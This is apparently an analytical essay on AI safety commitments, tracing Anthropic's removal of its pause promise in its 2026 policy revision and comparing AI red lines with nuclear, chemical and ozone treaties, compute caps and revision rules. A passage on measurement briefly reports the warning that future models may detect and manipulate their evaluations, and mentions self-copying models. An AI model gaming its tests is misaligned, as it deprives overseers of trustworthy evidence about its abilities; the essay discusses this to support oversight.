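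Anthropic itself judges whether a model has reached the threshold. Its policy requires a full outside review of the risk assessment only if the company concludes that a model has reached the threshold and also redacts so much from the public version that readers could not judge the conclusions for themselves. The threshold covers only AI research for now, although the policy mentions weapons development, energy and robotics as fields where similar acceleration could be dangerous.

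### Anthropic's removal of its pause commitment

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic changed the consequences attached to its thresholds. Its original policy, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with its own safety procedures. A later description, quoted in Williams and Freund's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

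A footnote in Anthropic's policy had always allowed an exception. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The policy's second version, in October 2024, broadened the exception to cover any case where a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards. In that case Anthropic could lower its own safeguards, but it said it would also press the US government to regulate.

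The new policy moves the more demanding safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry, and adds that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| | Earlier versions | Version 3.0, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | Pause training or deployment, subject to the footnote | Delay only in two specified situations |
| Next threshold for AI research | A model that can do all the work of an entry-level researcher | A model that can double the pace of progress |
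| Security against theft by states | A commitment at higher capability levels | A recommendation for the industry |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse | Required | Still required |
| Public account of overall risk | Not required | A report every three to six months |

Anthropic still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over everyone else, or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It makes no such promise if a close competitor has weak safeguards, which is what it expects. The remaining commitments therefore apply mainly when a delay would hurt it least.

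Its main reason is that a company that paused alone would fall behind, leaving the developers with the weakest protections to set the pace. In a separate announcement, Anthropic (2026) also blamed a political climate hostile to regulation and the difficulty of implementing the higher safeguards. For example, the research organisation RAND considers security against the most capable state hackers "currently not possible".

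The thresholds had also proved harder to measure than Anthropic expected. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available.

Williams and Freund also report the argument that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because a declaration could require a pause. American officials had the same kind of incentive when aid to Pakistan would end if they found that it had a bomb. Karnofsky, who had promoted if-then commitments in 2024, led the work on the new version of the policy.

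*Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by thezvi, reports that many outsiders considered the change a broken promise, and that some concluded no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. Anthropic had let people believe the pause was binding, although it could reply that the promise had always been conditional. Firstpost quotes the company as confirming that it would "no longer abide by its commitment to pause".

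Williams and Freund think Anthropic's old commitment to pause made releasing an unsafe model more damaging to its reputation, an effect close to an audience cost. They also think other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Still, they came to view the new policy more favourably than they had at first, mainly because its risk reports and published safety goals make the company more transparent. Losing the pause commitment worried them less than it worried others, partly because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. They think keeping the promise and later invoking the footnote would have encouraged the company to understate how much risk it was adding.

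Most of this was erosion, by the test that separates erosion from justified revision. Anthropic loosened its limit when, by its own account, some models had already come close to its thresholds. It did so before reaching the highest levels and explained its reasons, which is better than waiting for a breach. But its evidence was about the difficulty of compliance and measurement, and did not show that dangerous capabilities were safer than it had thought. Anthropic also dropped the entry-level researcher threshold, which was the nearer of two limits, and kept the more distant one.

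The argument about competitors is the best defence because it goes beyond the burden of pausing. A pause that only handed the lead to a less careful company might not reduce the danger at all. But by the policy's own account, this situation "has not yet arisen", and the old footnote would have covered it if it had.

An earlier revision had a better justification, because it was at least about the danger. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that a model's ability to operate and copy itself without help would lead to more tests, rather than automatically to stricter safeguards. It said that the capability, at the level it had first set, did not need those safeguards, though Anthropic was again judging its own claim.

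### What writers on AI take from treaties

The Global Call's organisers argue that rivals can agree on limits when the danger is great enough. They point out that governments negotiated the treaties on nuclear proliferation and biological weapons during the Cold War. They credit the Montreal Protocol with averting a global catastrophe, and note that inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention oversaw the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. For AI they envisage a binding treaty, national regulators and a technical body modelled on the IAEA.

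These examples, mostly successes, show that such agreements are possible, but the failures matter as much. The word "declared" matters because Syria's declaration omitted weapons that inspectors found only after Assad fell. The biological weapons treaty has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after joining it.

The organisers also mention the 1997 ban on landmines and the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, both of which smaller states concluded without the largest military powers. No state with nuclear weapons has joined the nuclear treaty. An AI agreement without the United States and China would leave out the governments with authority over most of the leading developers.

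Other writers borrow the idea of a limit with a built-in rule for changing it. *Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, proposes a worldwide cap on the computing power that anyone may use to train a model, with a procedure to lower the cap over time. A fixed cap would loosen by itself as programmers found more efficient methods:

effective computing power = operations used × efficiency of the method

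Suppose the cap is 10²⁵ operations and efficiency doubles every year. After three years, a developer at the cap could train a model as capable as one that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ operations at the start. To keep the limit equally strict, governments would have to cut the cap to an eighth of the original.

CFG's *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* proposes the opposite rule for the same figure. It would use 10²⁵ operations to identify models whose safety is unknown, and raise the figure once models of that size had proved safe. CFG's rule is meant to direct scrutiny at the newest models, while the other is meant to cap capability. But CFG's rule gives developers a reason to press for an early finding that large models are safe.

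UN Today objects to the comparison with aviation because governments had decades to build up aviation rules step by step, whereas they may have a few years at best for AI. It adds that UN negotiations need consensus among states with competing interests.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The speed of AI development affects measurement as well as diplomacy. Scientists spent most of the year preparing the 2026 ozone assessment, and the chemicals they studied did not change in the meantime. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Frequent revision may be sensible when the technology changes this fast, but it makes it hard for outsiders to tell which revisions matter.

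AI capabilities also rise unevenly, and a single test can miss them, whereas uranium enriched to 60% stays at 60% however an inspector samples it. Karnofsky points out that a model may seem to lack an ability until someone words the request differently, trains the model further or gives it better tools. It may also score well only because the answers were in its training data. Anthropic warns in its policy that future models may also be able to detect and manipulate tests.

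Seismic stations can detect a nuclear explosion from another continent, but nobody has an equivalent for AI models that cross a red line. Governments might estimate the size of a large training run from its chips and electricity use, but they could not work out from that what the finished model could do. They depend on the developer for most of the evidence, and the developer loses money if it shows that a model has crossed the line. The Pressler amendment had a similar flaw, since it relied on presidents to certify that Pakistan had no nuclear device, and those presidents wanted to keep aid flowing.

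An AI company that stops at its own red line also bears the loss itself, while its competitors gain. Governments faced the same problem with the nuclear test moratoria and managed it by making their restraint depend on each other's. Anthropic similarly promises to match careful competitors, but it admits that it will often lack the information to know whether the promise's conditions apply. The nuclear powers also stopped testing when they no longer needed to test much, whereas AI companies compete to sell more capable models.

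Some of these differences are encouraging. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, though it can't recall one that it has released for anyone to download. A handful of companies build the most advanced models, much as a few firms made most of the world's CFCs.

### Safeguards that could transfer

Outside assessment panels could help most with measurement. The UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI in August 2025, and the Global Call's organisers want it to identify red lines that are clear and verifiable. Ozone scientists could sample the air without a manufacturer's permission, but an AI panel would need access to models that companies have not released. Under the Paris Declaration, developers have to support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". To be useful, a panel would also have to report every few months,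 perhaps with short findings on single capabilities instead of one large assessment.

A revision rule fixed in advance would be easier to copy. Anthropic's chief executive and its safety policy officer now propose changes, the board approves them, and the company need not publish them until the day they take effect. The Montreal Protocol requires six months' notice before the parties consider a tighter schedule. An AI developer could tighten its limits immediately but give notice before loosening them, and let an outside body publish an opinion during the notice period. This would give employees, customers and regulators time to object, though it would not stop a determined company.

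Companies have little reason to accept such a rule while their competitors don't, but legislators could impose one. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require developers to publish safety frameworks, according to Anthropic. They could add a waiting period for any change that weakens a framework. Developers might then promise less at the start, as governments do when they expect a treaty to bind them.

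Trade limits would be harder to use for AI than they were for CFCs. A country that refused to buy CFCs from countries outside the treaty protected its own manufacturers, but most of the countries that signed the September statement have no leading AI developer to protect. Trade limits would deny their businesses the best models. The European Union's market might be large enough to make a foreign company comply anyway, though a ban would do little about models that people can download.
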